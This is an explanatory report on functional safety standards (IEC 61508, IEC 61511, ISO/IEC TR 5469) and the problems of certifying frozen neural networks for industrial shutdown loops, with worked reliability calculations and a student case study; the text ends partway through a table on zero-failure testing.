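# Certifying learned models for safety shutdown functions

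## How a shutdown loop works and how its reliability is measured

A safety shutdown function automatically stops a process or machine when a dangerous condition arises. Refineries, offshore platforms, railways and factories rely on such functions, and engineers call the discipline functional safety. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. The current edition dates from 2010, and a third is close. Voting on the final draft of its Part 1 ended on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, an entry in an online register of standards. Several industries have their own versions of the standard, such as IEC 61511 for process plants and ISO 26262 for cars. Under all of these standards, whoever builds a safety function must show that it will act with a stated reliability.

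In a conventional shutdown loop, an engineer writes the rule that triggers the shutdown. A learned model, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from parameters fitted to data during training. The models considered here are frozen, so their parameters do not change after training. Whether such a model can meet the standards when it commands the shutdown itself is disputed, and understanding the dispute requires knowing how conventional loops are rated.

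### A high-pressure trip

A plant's control system normally keeps the pressure in a gas vessel within range. If a blockage downstream stops the flow, the pressure can rise faster than the control system can correct it, and a separate safety loop has to act. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), describes such a loop. A dedicated pressure transmitter sends its reading to a logic solver, typically a programmable controller built for safety duty. If the reading exceeds a fixed limit, the "high-high" setpoint, the logic solver switches off the signal to a small solenoid valve. (A lower "high" setpoint only raises an alarm.) The solenoid valve then releases the air or hydraulic pressure holding the main shutdown valve open, and a spring closes the shutdown valve.

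The blockage is a demand, an event that requires the safety function to act. In the safe state, the valve is closed and the flow has stopped. Some systems cannot safely stop. A nuclear plant has to keep its cooling water running, and an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches an airport. A shutdown loop is easier in this respect because stopping is safe, and designers can arrange for common faults to lead to the safe state. If the solenoid loses power, the valve closes. If a transmitter's self-test finds an internal fault, the transmitter sends a value outside its valid range so that the logic solver does not treat it as a real pressure.

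This fail-safe design can cause spurious trips, which are shutdowns when no hazard is present. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, distinguish two main ways a safety system can fail, either by not performing on demand or by performing without a demand. Most of the damage from a spurious trip is lost production, though stopping and restarting a large plant carries its own risks, and an airbag that inflates on an open road can make the driver lose control. Designers who follow IEC 61511 therefore have to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for each function. A learned model needs the same limit, because one that ordered a shutdown every minute would never miss a demand but would make the plant impossible to run.

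Failure to act is harder to notice. A shutdown valve may stand open for a year without moving, and from the control room a stuck valve looks the same as a working one. Engineers call a failure "dangerous undetected" if it disables the safety action and automatic diagnostics don't reveal it. Such a failure is found only through a real demand or a proof test. To test a pressure transmitter, technicians close a manual valve to isolate it from the process, and operators block the loop's output so that the plant keeps running. The technicians then raise the pressure in the transmitter's tubing to the setpoint with a pump, and the operators check that the logic solver registers the right value and sets its output. If something has failed, the crew repairs it. The vessel lacks this protection while the output is blocked, so the operators must track the outage and compensate for it.

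### Random and systematic failures

Functional safety engineers classify failures by cause as well as by effect. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation such as corrosion or fatigue. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but engineers can estimate a failure rate from the records of many valves. A systematic failure comes from an existing fault in the specification, design, software or procedures, and it recurs whenever the triggering circumstances do. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, gives the example of a smoke detector mounted in the wrong place. The detector may never detect smoke even though it works perfectly, and an identical replacement in the same place would have the same problem.

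Engineers can put the rate of random failures into a calculation. Systematic failures are hard to treat this way because every copy of a product has the same flaw, and once someone removes it, the earlier count of failures no longer predicts anything. IEC 61508 therefore controls systematic failures through development rigour, graded by safety integrity level (SIL) from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, reproduces some of the tables that grade each development technique at each level. For example, automated checking of error-prone programming constructs has no recommendation at SIL 1 and SIL 2 but is "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and SIL 4, where a developer who leaves it out has to explain why.

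According to slides by the IEC (2022), SILs exist because of systematic failures, since designers in the 1970s had concentrated on random hardware failures and that was no longer enough for more complex systems. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that engineers apply each SIL's numerical targets only to random hardware faults and count every software fault as systematic.

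In the field, systematic failures are harder to separate from random ones. Lundteigen expects systematic faults to be the largest contributor to the failures that plant operators record. Manufacturers leave these faults out of their published rates. Maintenance crews often repair a device without removing the underlying cause, so the fault comes back at irregular times and operators include it in the failure rate. Engineers therefore already use a rate to describe some systematic failures whose cause they cannot remove, which is a relevant precedent for learned models.

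### The integrity levels in numbers

Each SIL corresponds to a band of permitted values on each of two scales. The PFD is the average probability that a safety function fails to act when a demand comes. The PFH is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | PFD (low demand) | PFH (high or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
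| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The PFD applies to low-demand functions, which face at most one demand a year on average. The pressure trip and an airbag are both examples. Engineers use the PFH for high-demand functions, which face more than one demand a year, such as the emergency stop on a machine, and for functions that keep equipment safe continuously during normal operation, such as railway signalling. Lundteigen concedes that people sometimes dispute the line at one demand a year and that it may have been a pragmatic choice. The case for having two measures is stronger. According to lecture notes from NTNU, when demands come often, the next one will probably arrive before anyone can bring the equipment to a safe state, so nearly every dangerous failure leads to a hazardous event.

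For a low-demand function, the hazard frequency is the demand rate multiplied by the PFD. A function with a PFD of 0.005 fails once in 200 demands. With one demand a year, an overpressure in the vessel would go unchecked about once in 200 years, before counting other protection such as a mechanical relief valve. Process plants use several layers of protection, so SIL 1 or SIL 2 is often enough for each layer. Railway signalling needs SIL 4 because there is little other protection if it fails.

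### Working out the PFD

Take a single channel, say the pressure transmitter. Let λ be its rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour, and let τ be the number of hours between proof tests. Assume that λ is constant and that each test finds every such failure, so that the transmitter is as good as new afterwards. The probability that it has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt as long as λt is small. This probability climbs in an almost straight line from zero to λτ, and then the next test resets it to zero. A demand can come at any moment in between, so the figure that counts is the average height of the line, which is half its peak:

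PFD = λ × τ / 2

With a failure rate of one per million hours and a yearly test (every 8,760 hours), λτ is 0.00876 and the PFD is about 0.0044, which is in the SIL 2 band. Testing every six months would halve the PFD to 0.0022 without changing the transmitter's failure rate.

The SIL applies to the whole loop, however, and the PFDs of its parts add up. One of Lundteigen's worked examples assumes yearly tests and failure rates per million hours of 1 for a sensor, 0.1 for the logic solver and 3 for a valve. A loop with one of each would have a PFD of 0.0044 + 0.0004 + 0.0131, or about 0.018, which is SIL 1. Most of that comes from the valve. The loop in the example has three sensors, any two of which can trigger the trip, and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. This lowers the total to 0.000745, which is SIL 3 by the bands above (the example lists it as SIL 2, apparently by mistake).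 The calculation assumes that duplicate devices fail independently. Common cause failures, which disable several of them together, would raise the total.

In addition to a sufficiently low PFD, IEC 61508 requires each part of the loop to tolerate a minimum number of hardware faults. This guards against designers using optimistic failure rates in the PFD formula. The minimum is stricter for devices whose failure modes are not completely known, which usually include programmable controllers. The measures against systematic failures are required as well.

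### What a certificate covers

When suppliers advertise "SIL 3" transmitters and controllers, they mean that these components can support safety functions up to that level. A SIL is not a property of a component, according to *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component* (2025), a note by the automation equipment maker Omron. Omron's *Suppliers are quoting that their products conform to IEC 61508*, which reproduces IEC guidance, adds that a loop made entirely of suitable parts can still miss its target, for example because somebody installed one of them wrongly.

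Most certificates cover components. Independent firms, chiefly the TÜV companies in Germany and exida, assess a product against IEC 61508 and issue the certificate. The manufacturer must also supply a safety manual. According to the 61508 Association's *FS Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2023), the manual must contain everything an integrator needs to build the component into a safety system. IEC 61508 does not require components to be certified, but it does require proof that they are dependable and suit the application. The 61508 Association's *The 61508 Project Engineers Hymn sheet* (2023) states bluntly that a certificate alone proves neither. The loop designer needs the report behind the certificate, with its reliability data and conditions of use.

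The same firms certify development tools and procedures. A manufacturer writes its methods into manuals and has an assessor confirm that the manuals comply, so that it doesn't have to justify the methods from scratch for each new delivery. The manuals can be strict. ABB's safety manual for its AC 800M controller, which TÜV Süd has certified, allows programmers to use a text-based language for functions up to SIL 3 but forbids program loops in it.

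IEC 61511 requires an independent functional safety assessment of the installed loop before start-up and further assessments during operation. The assessors, often from an outside company, spot-check the main documents and interview the people responsible. According to BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the draft of the new IEC 61508 still lets engineers apply the standard to part of a safety function, but doing so gives no final SIL statement for that part. A certificate for a learned model could therefore cover, at most, the model's capability to serve in a loop of a given SIL, and somebody would still have to assess the loop itself.

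### Where a learned model could sit

A learned model would add little to the pressure trip, which compares one number with a limit and needs no training data. A model is worth considering where no engineer can write the rule, which might happen at three places in the loop.

A model could interpret a sensor's output. A camera can monitor a plant for flames, but it produces millions of pixel values that must be turned into "fire" or "no fire" before conventional logic can act. A model could also make the trip decision, for example by ordering a shutdown when pressure, temperature and flow readings form a pattern that tends to precede a runaway reaction. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, show a trained function in this role, in the logic solver, but foresee AI inside a safety function only "in rare cases". They see more use for AI in a third role, diagnosis,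 where it helps engineers classify failures and trace their causes. A diagnostic model might flag a transmitter whose readings have begun to drift, but it would not command anything.

The effect of a model's error depends on the model's position in the loop, as does the strictness of the standards' rules on AI. A model that interprets the sensor or makes the decision causes a dangerous failure if it misses a real hazard, and a spurious trip if it signals one that does not exist. If a diagnostic model makes a mistake, the loop can still act, but a hidden fault may go undetected until the next proof test. This weakens the safety claim only if the designer has taken credit for the diagnostics, either by counting some failures as detected or by lengthening the test interval, because λ or τ in the formula then depends on the model.

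### Deterministic models and statistical errors

A frozen network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. Given the same input on the same hardware and software, it produces the same output, apart from small rounding effects in some implementations. If it misses the flame in an image, it will miss it every time it processes that image. By the definitions above, its errors are systematic failures, like software bugs, but developers nearly always report them as rates, such as one miss in a thousand images.

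The chance lies in the inputs. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, work through a toy classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured value: left if the value is at or below a threshold, right if it is above. The rule is as deterministic as the pressure trip. But the values of left objects scatter around their mean in a bell curve, and some land on the wrong side. If the threshold lies three standard deviations above that mean, the rule misplaces about one left object in 740. More generally, let p(x) be the probability that input x occurs, and let e(x) be 1 if the model errs on x and 0 if it does not. Then

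probability of error = the sum of p(x) × e(x) over all inputs x

After training, e does not change, so all the randomness is in p. Conventional software also has an e(x), but a programmer who finds a bug can usually trace it to a line of code and correct it. A network's errors are scattered among inputs that nobody can list in advance, and they can't be traced to a line of code.

Braband, of Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certifier TÜV Rheinland, conclude that the model should receive part of the budget for random dangerous failures. In the example above, the transmitter's hardware uses 0.0044 of the 0.01 allowed for a SIL 2 loop, which leaves 0.0056 for the model, the logic solver and the valve together. Even if the model received all of that, it could miss at most about one demand in 180. The requirement is much stricter in high-demand operation, where a model that faces one demand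 an hour has to miss fewer than one in a million to stay within the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, rejects this approach. Khlaaf argues that software failures are systematic, and that measuring software safety as if they were random is technically infeasible and does not help anyone find the underlying design flaws. Khlaaf is right that it does not help find the flaws, since a failure rate does not show which flames the camera misses. But calling the measurement infeasible goes too far, because the sum above has a definite value if p does. The difficulty is in finding p. Braband and Schäbe call their own example academic because they assumed the bell curves, and no one has a formula for the images that a camera will see over ten years.

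An assessor can accept an error rate only if it comes with a statement of the conditions under which it holds. These operating conditions are the stated range of environments and inputs that the developer's safety claim covers. In vehicles and aviation they are usually called the operational design domain, and Khlaaf wants developers to define one for AI systems generally. For the flame camera, they might include a maximum distance and a minimum light level. The operational profile covers only how often each kind of demand or input occurs in real use.

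Suppose that the flame model's operating conditions include both clear air and steam, and that it misses 1 fire in 1,000 in clear air and 1 in 25 through steam. In a plant where 5% of fires start in steam, it misses a fraction of 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.04, or about 0.003, which fits the SIL 2 band. In a plant where 40% do, the same model misses about 0.017, which by itself limits the loop to SIL 1, even though the plant is within the model's operating conditions. A pressure transmitter's failure rate also depends on its surroundings, such as heat and vibration, but its designers don't need to know how common each cause of overpressure is, because any reading above the limit trips the valve.

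## What functional safety standards demand of a learned component

IEC 61508's entry on AI is narrower than many engineers believe, although a neural network faces other obstacles in the standard. These engineers believe that the standard advises against AI above SIL 1, and *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, presents this as the standard's key guidance on AI. Lundteigen goes further and writes that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI at all.

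### The table entry on artificial intelligence

Table A.2 of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, lists techniques for designing software architecture and grades each one by SIL. Row 5 is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and Braband and Schäbe quote its grade as NR, "not recommended", from SIL 2 to SIL 4. Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021) point out in *AI at work* that at SIL 1 the table neither recommends the technique nor advises against it. Lundteigen explains that NR is strong advice against a technique, and that a developer who uses the technique anyway should justify the choice.

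The rows around row 5 cover fault detection, error-detecting codes, retrying a failed operation and falling back to reduced performance, which are all ways for a system to cope with its own faults. Clause C.3.9 in Part 7 of the standard describes AI as able to support fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and supervision "in a very efficient way". Braband and Schäbe conclude that the standard treats AI as a reaction to a fault inside the control system, which would make the system unpredictable. On their reading, row 5 does not apply to a network that looks for flames, because the network carries out the shutdown loop's normal job and does not react to a fault in the loop.

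This reading fits the text better than the popular one. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) also reads the row as being about fault correction, and gives dynamic reconfiguration as the reason for the advice. Dynamic reconfiguration, which has its own row with the same NR grade, means software rearranging itself while running. Unlike a frozen network, a network that keeps learning after installation does this, because it changes its own parameters.

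Table A.2 therefore counts against a network that repairs faults or keeps learning in a SIL 2 loop. It does not mention a frozen network that detects a flame and initiates the trip, but that omission is not approval. Such a network must still meet every other requirement in Part 3, and those requirements are harder to argue away than row 5.

Lundteigen bases the stricter verdict on four properties that Part 3 requires of safety software. The specification has to be correct, but developers specify a network's behaviour mostly through training data. The design has to be free of intrinsic faults, but nobody can review a network's code for them in the usual way. The software has to be simple enough to understand and verify fully, which a large network is not. It also has to behave predictably, but a network trained on incomplete data can behave unexpectedly. *Locks for the use of IEC 61508 to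 ML Safety-Critical Applications*, from the French industrial risk institute INERIS, also finds the obstacles in the standard's general concepts. It proposes a new safety life cycle, a minimum level of transparency and explainability, and evidence of robustness from formal verification, testing and new metrics.

Process plants may face a more explicit prohibition. *Artificial Intelligence in Safety Systems is Coming*, a page by the safety consultancy Kenexis, quotes a requirement in IEC 61511 that the system "does not use artificial intelligence or dynamic reconfiguration". Kenexis says the requirement concerns how engineers configure general-purpose programmable controllers for safety use. It therefore seems to rule out a neural network inside such a controller more clearly than one inside a purchased flame camera.

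### Usage levels and technology classes

The main international guidance on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, which the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted unchanged and published as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). As a technical report (TR), it contains guidance but no binding requirements. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, notes that courts still look to such documents to see how the profession thinks things should be done.

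TR 5469 classifies each use of AI in two ways. The usage level describes how directly the AI affects a safety function. The gas plant examples below do not come from the document.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can decide automatically | A network that trips the plant when it detects a flame |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot decide automatically | A network that checks the pressure transmitter for drift |
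| B1 | Serves only during development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that generates the trip program |
| B2 | Serves only during development, with no automatic decision | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A model that runs the process and so changes how often a trip is needed |
| D | Lies outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of segregation | A production forecast on an isolated computer |

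The technology class describes how far engineers can assure the AI itself. In class I, they can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In class III, the standards are also not enough, and engineers cannot identify such methods.

One product can contain elements of different classes. The software libraries that multiply a network's numbers are ordinary code and belong in class I, while the deep learning model that uses them is more likely to be in class II or III. Under TR 5469, a trained component can still belong in class I, and engineers can apply the existing standards to it, if they can analyse and verify its parameters after training. An engineer can check a single number, so the "left or right" classifier described earlier would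 probably qualify even if it had learned its threshold from data, but a network with a million parameters would not.

TR 5469 combines the two scales in a table. For usage levels A1 to C, the rules depend on the class:

- For class I, the risk reduction concepts of existing standards apply.
- For class II, the developer needs an "appropriate set of requirements", which combines those concepts with additional methods suited to the usage level.
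- For class III, the table states that no adequate set of properties and methods was known when the document appeared.

At level D, the existing concepts are enough for any class because the AI cannot affect the safety function. A model may continue to learn in operation only at this level.

A network that trips the plant is at level A1, while one that only diagnoses the sensor is at level A2. Deep networks in either role are in class II at best. The table has the same wording for both cases, so they differ in how demanding the additional requirements are. TR 5469 adds that the assessment of a diagnostic function can change with its role, since the function may be critical to safety or one minor contributor among many. A network that monitors the pressure transmitter for drift therefore needs much stronger evidence if the operator has lengthened the proof test interval because of it than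 if it only sends advice to the maintenance crew. The verdict on class III also applies to diagnostic networks, so an unassurable model remains unacceptable if it is moved from the trip decision to diagnostics.

The boundary between classes II and III is a matter of judgement. TR 5469 works through two examples, both at level A1, and places both in class II. The first is a camera network that perceives the surroundings of a car. The second, which is closer to a shutdown loop, is a mobile warehouse robot with cameras and a neural network that estimates the distance to everything in view. Conventional software turns these distances into a three-dimensional scene, checks for a safety violation and, if it finds one, orders a protective stop. TR 5469 leaves everything except the network and its output to existing standards.

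They put the robot's network in class II because they could name methods for every property that mattered, such as robustness and verifiability. The worked analysis, however, consists mainly of questions, such as how to decide when verification is complete, and types of evidence, such as test plans, predetermined stopping criteria and an analysis of process failures. It contains no measured error rate and no argument that the methods together would support a particular SIL. A class II rating therefore means that a developer has a plan for the evidence, but an assessor still has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

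Ladkin criticises TR 5469 for describing an AI system as one part that holds knowledge learned from data and another that queries it to produce an output such as a prediction. Ladkin finds that this description does not fit experimental aircraft in which NASA used a neural network to adjust the flight controls continuously. The objection has less force for shutdown functions, because a flame detector with a frozen model does produce a prediction from an image. But Ladkin also makes a broader point that does apply to shutdown functions, which is that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software whose internal workings nobody can analyse. Statistical evaluation could fill the gap in theory, but Ladkin calls it controversial for safety software. While TR 5469 was still a draft, Becker and colleagues had described probabilistic acceptance criteria as both promising and controversial.

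### The next editions

The classes will matter more once they are part of IEC 61508 itself. According to BSI's published scope for the draft third edition, the standard applies in full to class I software, but applies to class II software only in combination with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not apply to class III software, although a note allows engineers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could then correctly describe a computer running a class III network as suitable for SIL 3, but that description would not cover the network's decisions.

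The third edition has not yet replaced the 2010 one, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as its expected publication date. The IEC lists the clarification on AI among the main changes in the new Part 1. The old row on AI and fault correction may also change, since it is under review for future editions of Part 3, according to TR 5469.

TS 22440 is the successor to TR 5469. According to BSI, it is being written by a joint working group of AI specialists from an ISO/IEC committee and functional safety specialists from the IEC committee responsible for IEC 61508. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft in spring 2026. Its comment period closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC's project entry for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. If the next edition of IEC 61508 is published before TS 22440 is complete, developers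 of class II components will have a standard that covers their product in principle but refers them to unfinished requirements.

The railway industry is more cautious. Its European software standard, EN 50716, lists AI and machine learning in its table of architecture techniques. In April 2026 the standards body CENELEC circulated a draft amendment, with comments due by 26 June. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, which reproduces much of the draft, gives April 2027 as the planned publication date. The amendment clarifies, without adding technical requirements, that the table applies to software that runs in operation, and not directly to support tools such as an AI system that helps write code or test cases.

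For operational software, the draft lists problems that its drafters are not confident existing techniques, or those under development, can solve. Developers have to show that the training data are complete and accurate enough, verify the trained software, and confirm that it has learned the right function. They also have to deal with adversarial attacks and the model's lack of causal understanding.

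This is hard to reconcile with the class II ratings in TR 5469, which treats the available methods as good enough to start from. One reason may be that railway signalling needs SIL 4, whereas the protective stop on a warehouse robot usually needs a lower level. The questions also differed, since TR 5469 asks whether engineers can identify suitable methods, while the railway drafters asked whether they could be confident that those methods would work.

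### Evidence for data, training and weights

The 61508 Association's *CASS GUIDE 508 SW IEC61508 3 Software TOES v3.3* (2023) describes the evidence an assessor looks for in conventional safety software. Every safety requirement must have at least one validation case, with the input signals and expected outputs written down in advance. The design must be modular, and its safety-related part must be as small and simple as practicable. Reviewers must have approved the design, and the software's developers should not be the ones who validate it. An independent person must review the validation plan at SIL 1, an independent department at SIL 2, and an independent organisation at SIL 3 and SIL 4.

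Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the tables of IEC 61508-3 row by row and marks most techniques as applicable to AI elements. Formally, the annex covers only class I elements. It is most useful where it distinguishes general-purpose code, which can be treated conventionally, from the trained model, which often cannot.

For class II elements, TR 5469 divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and human expertise (training belongs to this stage), and processing inputs into outputs. At each stage the developer chooses the properties that matter, breaks them down into specific topics, selects methods for each topic and sets acceptance criteria. For the warehouse robot, robustness to disturbed images matters when the cameras acquire data and when the network processes the images. A difference between the training environment and the warehouse matters during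 training and processing. An overall argument then has to connect the acceptance criteria to a tolerable level of risk.

#### Requirements

"Close the valve if the pressure exceeds the limit" is a complete specification for the pressure trip, but a tester cannot check "detect every fire" without knowing what counts as a fire. TR 5469 describes the same difficulty in defining every possible case of a pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair. It also points to a partial solution in standards for protective sensors, which require a certain number of pixels or measurements to return a value within a stated tolerance, whatever the technology. For the flame camera, a developer could require an alarm within two seconds for any flame that fills at least 100 pixels.

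Such a requirement specifies how large the flame must be, but not what a flame looks like. The network learns that from the training images and their labels, so the data need their own specification. In the car example, TR 5469 lists the amount of data, object types, weather, location and background. It also suggests having two people annotate each image independently and a third check a random 10%. For the flame camera, the specification would have to include fires behind steam, as well as welding sparks and reflected sunlight labelled "no fire". Labelling a small flame "no fire" has a similar effect to writing the wrong setpoint into the specification of a pressure trip.

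#### Traceability

In conventional software, an engineer can trace a safety requirement to the module that implements it and the test that checks it. Annex A marks this traceability as applicable to AI. The railway draft gives a more sceptical assessment, because developers of a learned model do not break the system requirements down into software components. Both assessments are reasonable, since they concern different parts of the chain. A developer can trace a requirement to a section of the dataset, a training run, a model version and a test result, but not to particular weights. If the camera misses a fire behind steam, the developer can at least find out how many steam images the training set contained.

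The data therefore need the same version control as source code. TR 5469 calls for records of where the data came from, who has access to them and how good they are. It also recommends a protocol, written in advance, that states which events will trigger a model update and what the developer must then do. In modular software, a team that corrects one module retests that module and any others it affects. But retraining can change every weight in a network, so a correction for steam could make the camera perform worse in clear air, and the developer has to repeat the tests for all conditions.

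#### Code review

The railway draft divides machine learning into parts that programmers write and parts that training produces. Programmers write the untrained model and the algorithm that trains it, and they must develop both under the standard if the function has a SIL. Annex A makes a similar distinction for the software that runs the finished network. Coding standards and static analysis, which checks a program without running it, both work for the libraries. For the model, coding standards are "very difficult" to apply, and static analysis can be more difficult than it is for the libraries. The annex also treats tools separately. Developers commonly train models with general-purpose software such as TensorFlow, which has no safety certificate, and then use a safety-certified tool to convert them for operation.

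A reviewer learns very little from reading a network's weights, because there is no written rule to compare them with. A conventional standard can limit a module's complexity by its number of lines, but for a network TR 5469 proposes limiting the number of nodes, connections or layers instead. These limits may make the network easier to analyse without making its weights readable.

TR 5469 therefore shifts part of the review to the training process. It recommends a process failure mode and effects analysis, a method in which a team goes through each step of a process and asks how it could go wrong, what would follow and how to prevent it. The aim is to find sources of bias and other limitations before anyone installs the model. For the flame camera, part of the analysis might look like this:

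| Training step | Possible failure | Effect | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting images | The set contains few fires behind steam | The model misses fires in steam | Set a minimum number of images for each condition |
| Labelling | Annotators overlook small flames | The model ignores fires at an early stage | Have a second person label each image |
| Dividing the data | Images of the same fire go into both the training and test sets | The measured miss rate is too low | Keep all images of one fire in the same set |
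| Converting the model | Rounding changes borderline results | The installed model differs from the tested one | Repeat the tests on the installed version |

This is probably the closest equivalent to a code review, because independent reviewers can examine each step and ask for records. But the team can only list failures that it thinks of. A well-run process can still produce a network that recognises fires by the smoke-blackened walls of the test site, and nobody would find this flaw by inspecting the labels.

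#### Structural coverage

Programmers measure how much of a program their tests have exercised. IEC 61508-3 lists several such measures, including the share of statements that have run and the share of branches, the paths out of each decision, that the program has followed. A test suite with 100% branch coverage exercises every path out of every decision at least once.

Neural networks usually have no branching statements. The program applies the same weights through the same multiplications and additions for every image, so testing a single image can achieve full statement coverage while showing almost nothing about how the network will handle the next one. Annex A accepts structural coverage for the libraries and for the code that describes the model, but states that this coverage is less informative than it is for traditional code, and that adequate coverage of the input space can be difficult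 to achieve.

The input space, the set of all possible inputs, is enormous for images. A small colour picture of 160 by 160 pixels has 76,800 values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of different pictures has about 185,000 digits. Testers have to divide this space into groups, such as near and distant flames, bright and dim light, or clear air and steam. Six conditions at four levels each give 4,096 combinations. A tester can often confirm from the code that conventional software treats all inputs in a group alike, but has to assume this for a network. A successful test with one dim, distant flame is therefore weaker evidence about the next one than it would be for conventional software.

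#### Assurance cases

All these substitutes depend on the application, so they fit poorly with tables that prescribe techniques for each SIL. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* argues that such fixed rules can hardly work for machine learning. Instead, it proposes an assurance case, a structured argument that the measures chosen for a particular system are sufficient, with evidence for each step. TR 5469 also suggests an assurance case as one way to present its overall argument.

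A SIL table lets the developer and assessor look up what the standard expects. An assurance case is more flexible, but the developer has to justify the choice of evidence as well as the evidence itself, and two assessors may disagree about whether the argument is good enough. However, the tables offer little help where the listed technique, such as branch coverage, does not reveal the faults that matter.

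### A worked attempt: the Chalmers access gate

*Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026), a student project in Sweden, shows what this evidence looks like in practice. The prototype, developed at Chalmers University of Technology with the research institute RISE, uses a camera to monitor a gate to an area with a rotating machine. If a neural network recognises an authorised person, the gate unlocks and the machine switches to a low-energy mode. The dangerous failure is admitting someone without authorisation. Turning away an authorised person is only a nuisance, much like a spurious trip.

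The students followed the machinery standards ISO 12100 and ISO 13849-1 rather than IEC 61508, and took principles for data and assurance from ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. They derived a list of safety functions from a risk analysis, then wrote a requirements specification with a test method for each function. From this they developed requirements for the AI, with acceptance criteria, and separate requirements for the dataset, each with a possible flaw, a metric and a countermeasure. An assurance case connected the top-level goal of acceptable safety to subgoals for fail-safe logic, model reliability, data quality, testing and remaining risks.

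They also specified the operating conditions: a fixed indoor camera, stable artificial light and a largely unchanging background. The software stored each image with a time, a label, a dataset version and a checksum (a short code computed from the file that reveals any later alteration). This made the data traceable, much as TR 5469 recommends.

The evidence at the end of this chain was much weaker than the rest of it. The first dataset had 1,800 images in four classes: 650 each of two people, 200 of a third, and 300 of backgrounds, objects and other "unknowns". The students used 70% for training and 20% for validation, which left 180 images for the final test. They could only photograph people who consented, which limited the variety of faces. Yet the gate has to refuse anyone not on the list, and the students acknowledge that this makes the range of possible inputs broad and not fully controllable.

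Strangers are a particular concern because the network's last layer distributes a total probability of 100% among the classes it knows, even if the person in front of the camera belongs to none of them. The students required at least 95% confidence before the gate would open. This helps only if the network is less confident about strangers than about the people it has learned to recognise, and testing a handful of faces is not enough to show whether it is.

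The target was to admit no more than 1% of unauthorised people. The students assumed that the gate would be used about ten times a year, and concluded that it would let in at most one unauthorised person in ten years. That rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, just outside the SIL 1 band, and excludes failures of the camera, lock and control logic. The best version of the network was 97% accurate. Accuracy combines wrongful admissions with wrongful refusals, so this figure alone is not enough to tell whether the network met the 1% target.

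A small change to the logging removed evidence that the operator needed. At first the system recorded every recognition attempt, but with more than ten attempts a second the database grew too quickly, so the students kept only the attempts that the network classified as "authorized". The log still records any wrongful admission, but it omits authorised people whom the system turned away, so the operator could not use it to check the target of at most 5% wrongful refusals.

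Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson conclude that AI could support safety applications to a certain extent, and that going further would require a larger and better dataset, wider testing and more work on the standards. Their project also suggests that two students could produce most of the documents an assessor would ask for, from the risk analysis to the assurance case, but not enough test data to show that the network met its error target.

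## Showing a failure rate by testing and operation

The students at Chalmers wanted their gate to admit no more than 1% of unauthorised people. If they split every class of images in the same proportions, their final test included about 30 images of unauthorised people ("unknowns"). A network that admits 5% of unauthorised people has a 21% chance of refusing all 30, so even a perfect result would not have shown that the gate met the 1% target.

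### The zero-failure test

Suppose that a model misses each demand with probability p, and that a miss on one demand has no effect on the next. The chance that it handles n demands in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that p is below some limit, a tester makes n so large that a model exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The top of this fraction is very nearly −3, and for small p the bottom is very nearly −p, so

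n ≈ 3/p

*Anwendung Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bahntechnik für sicherheitsrelevante Anwendungen* (Braband and Schäbe, 2022), an article on AI in railways, gives the same rule in reverse: after n correct decisions and no wrong ones, the upper limit on the error probability is 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. For a function that works continuously, with a rate of λ dangerous failures per hour, the chance of getting through T hours without one is e^(−λT), so showing that the rate is no higher than λ takes T ≈ 3/λ hours without a dangerous failure.

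| Limit to show | Level whose upper limit this is | Failure-free evidence for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFD 0.01 | SIL 2 | 300 demands | 460 demands |
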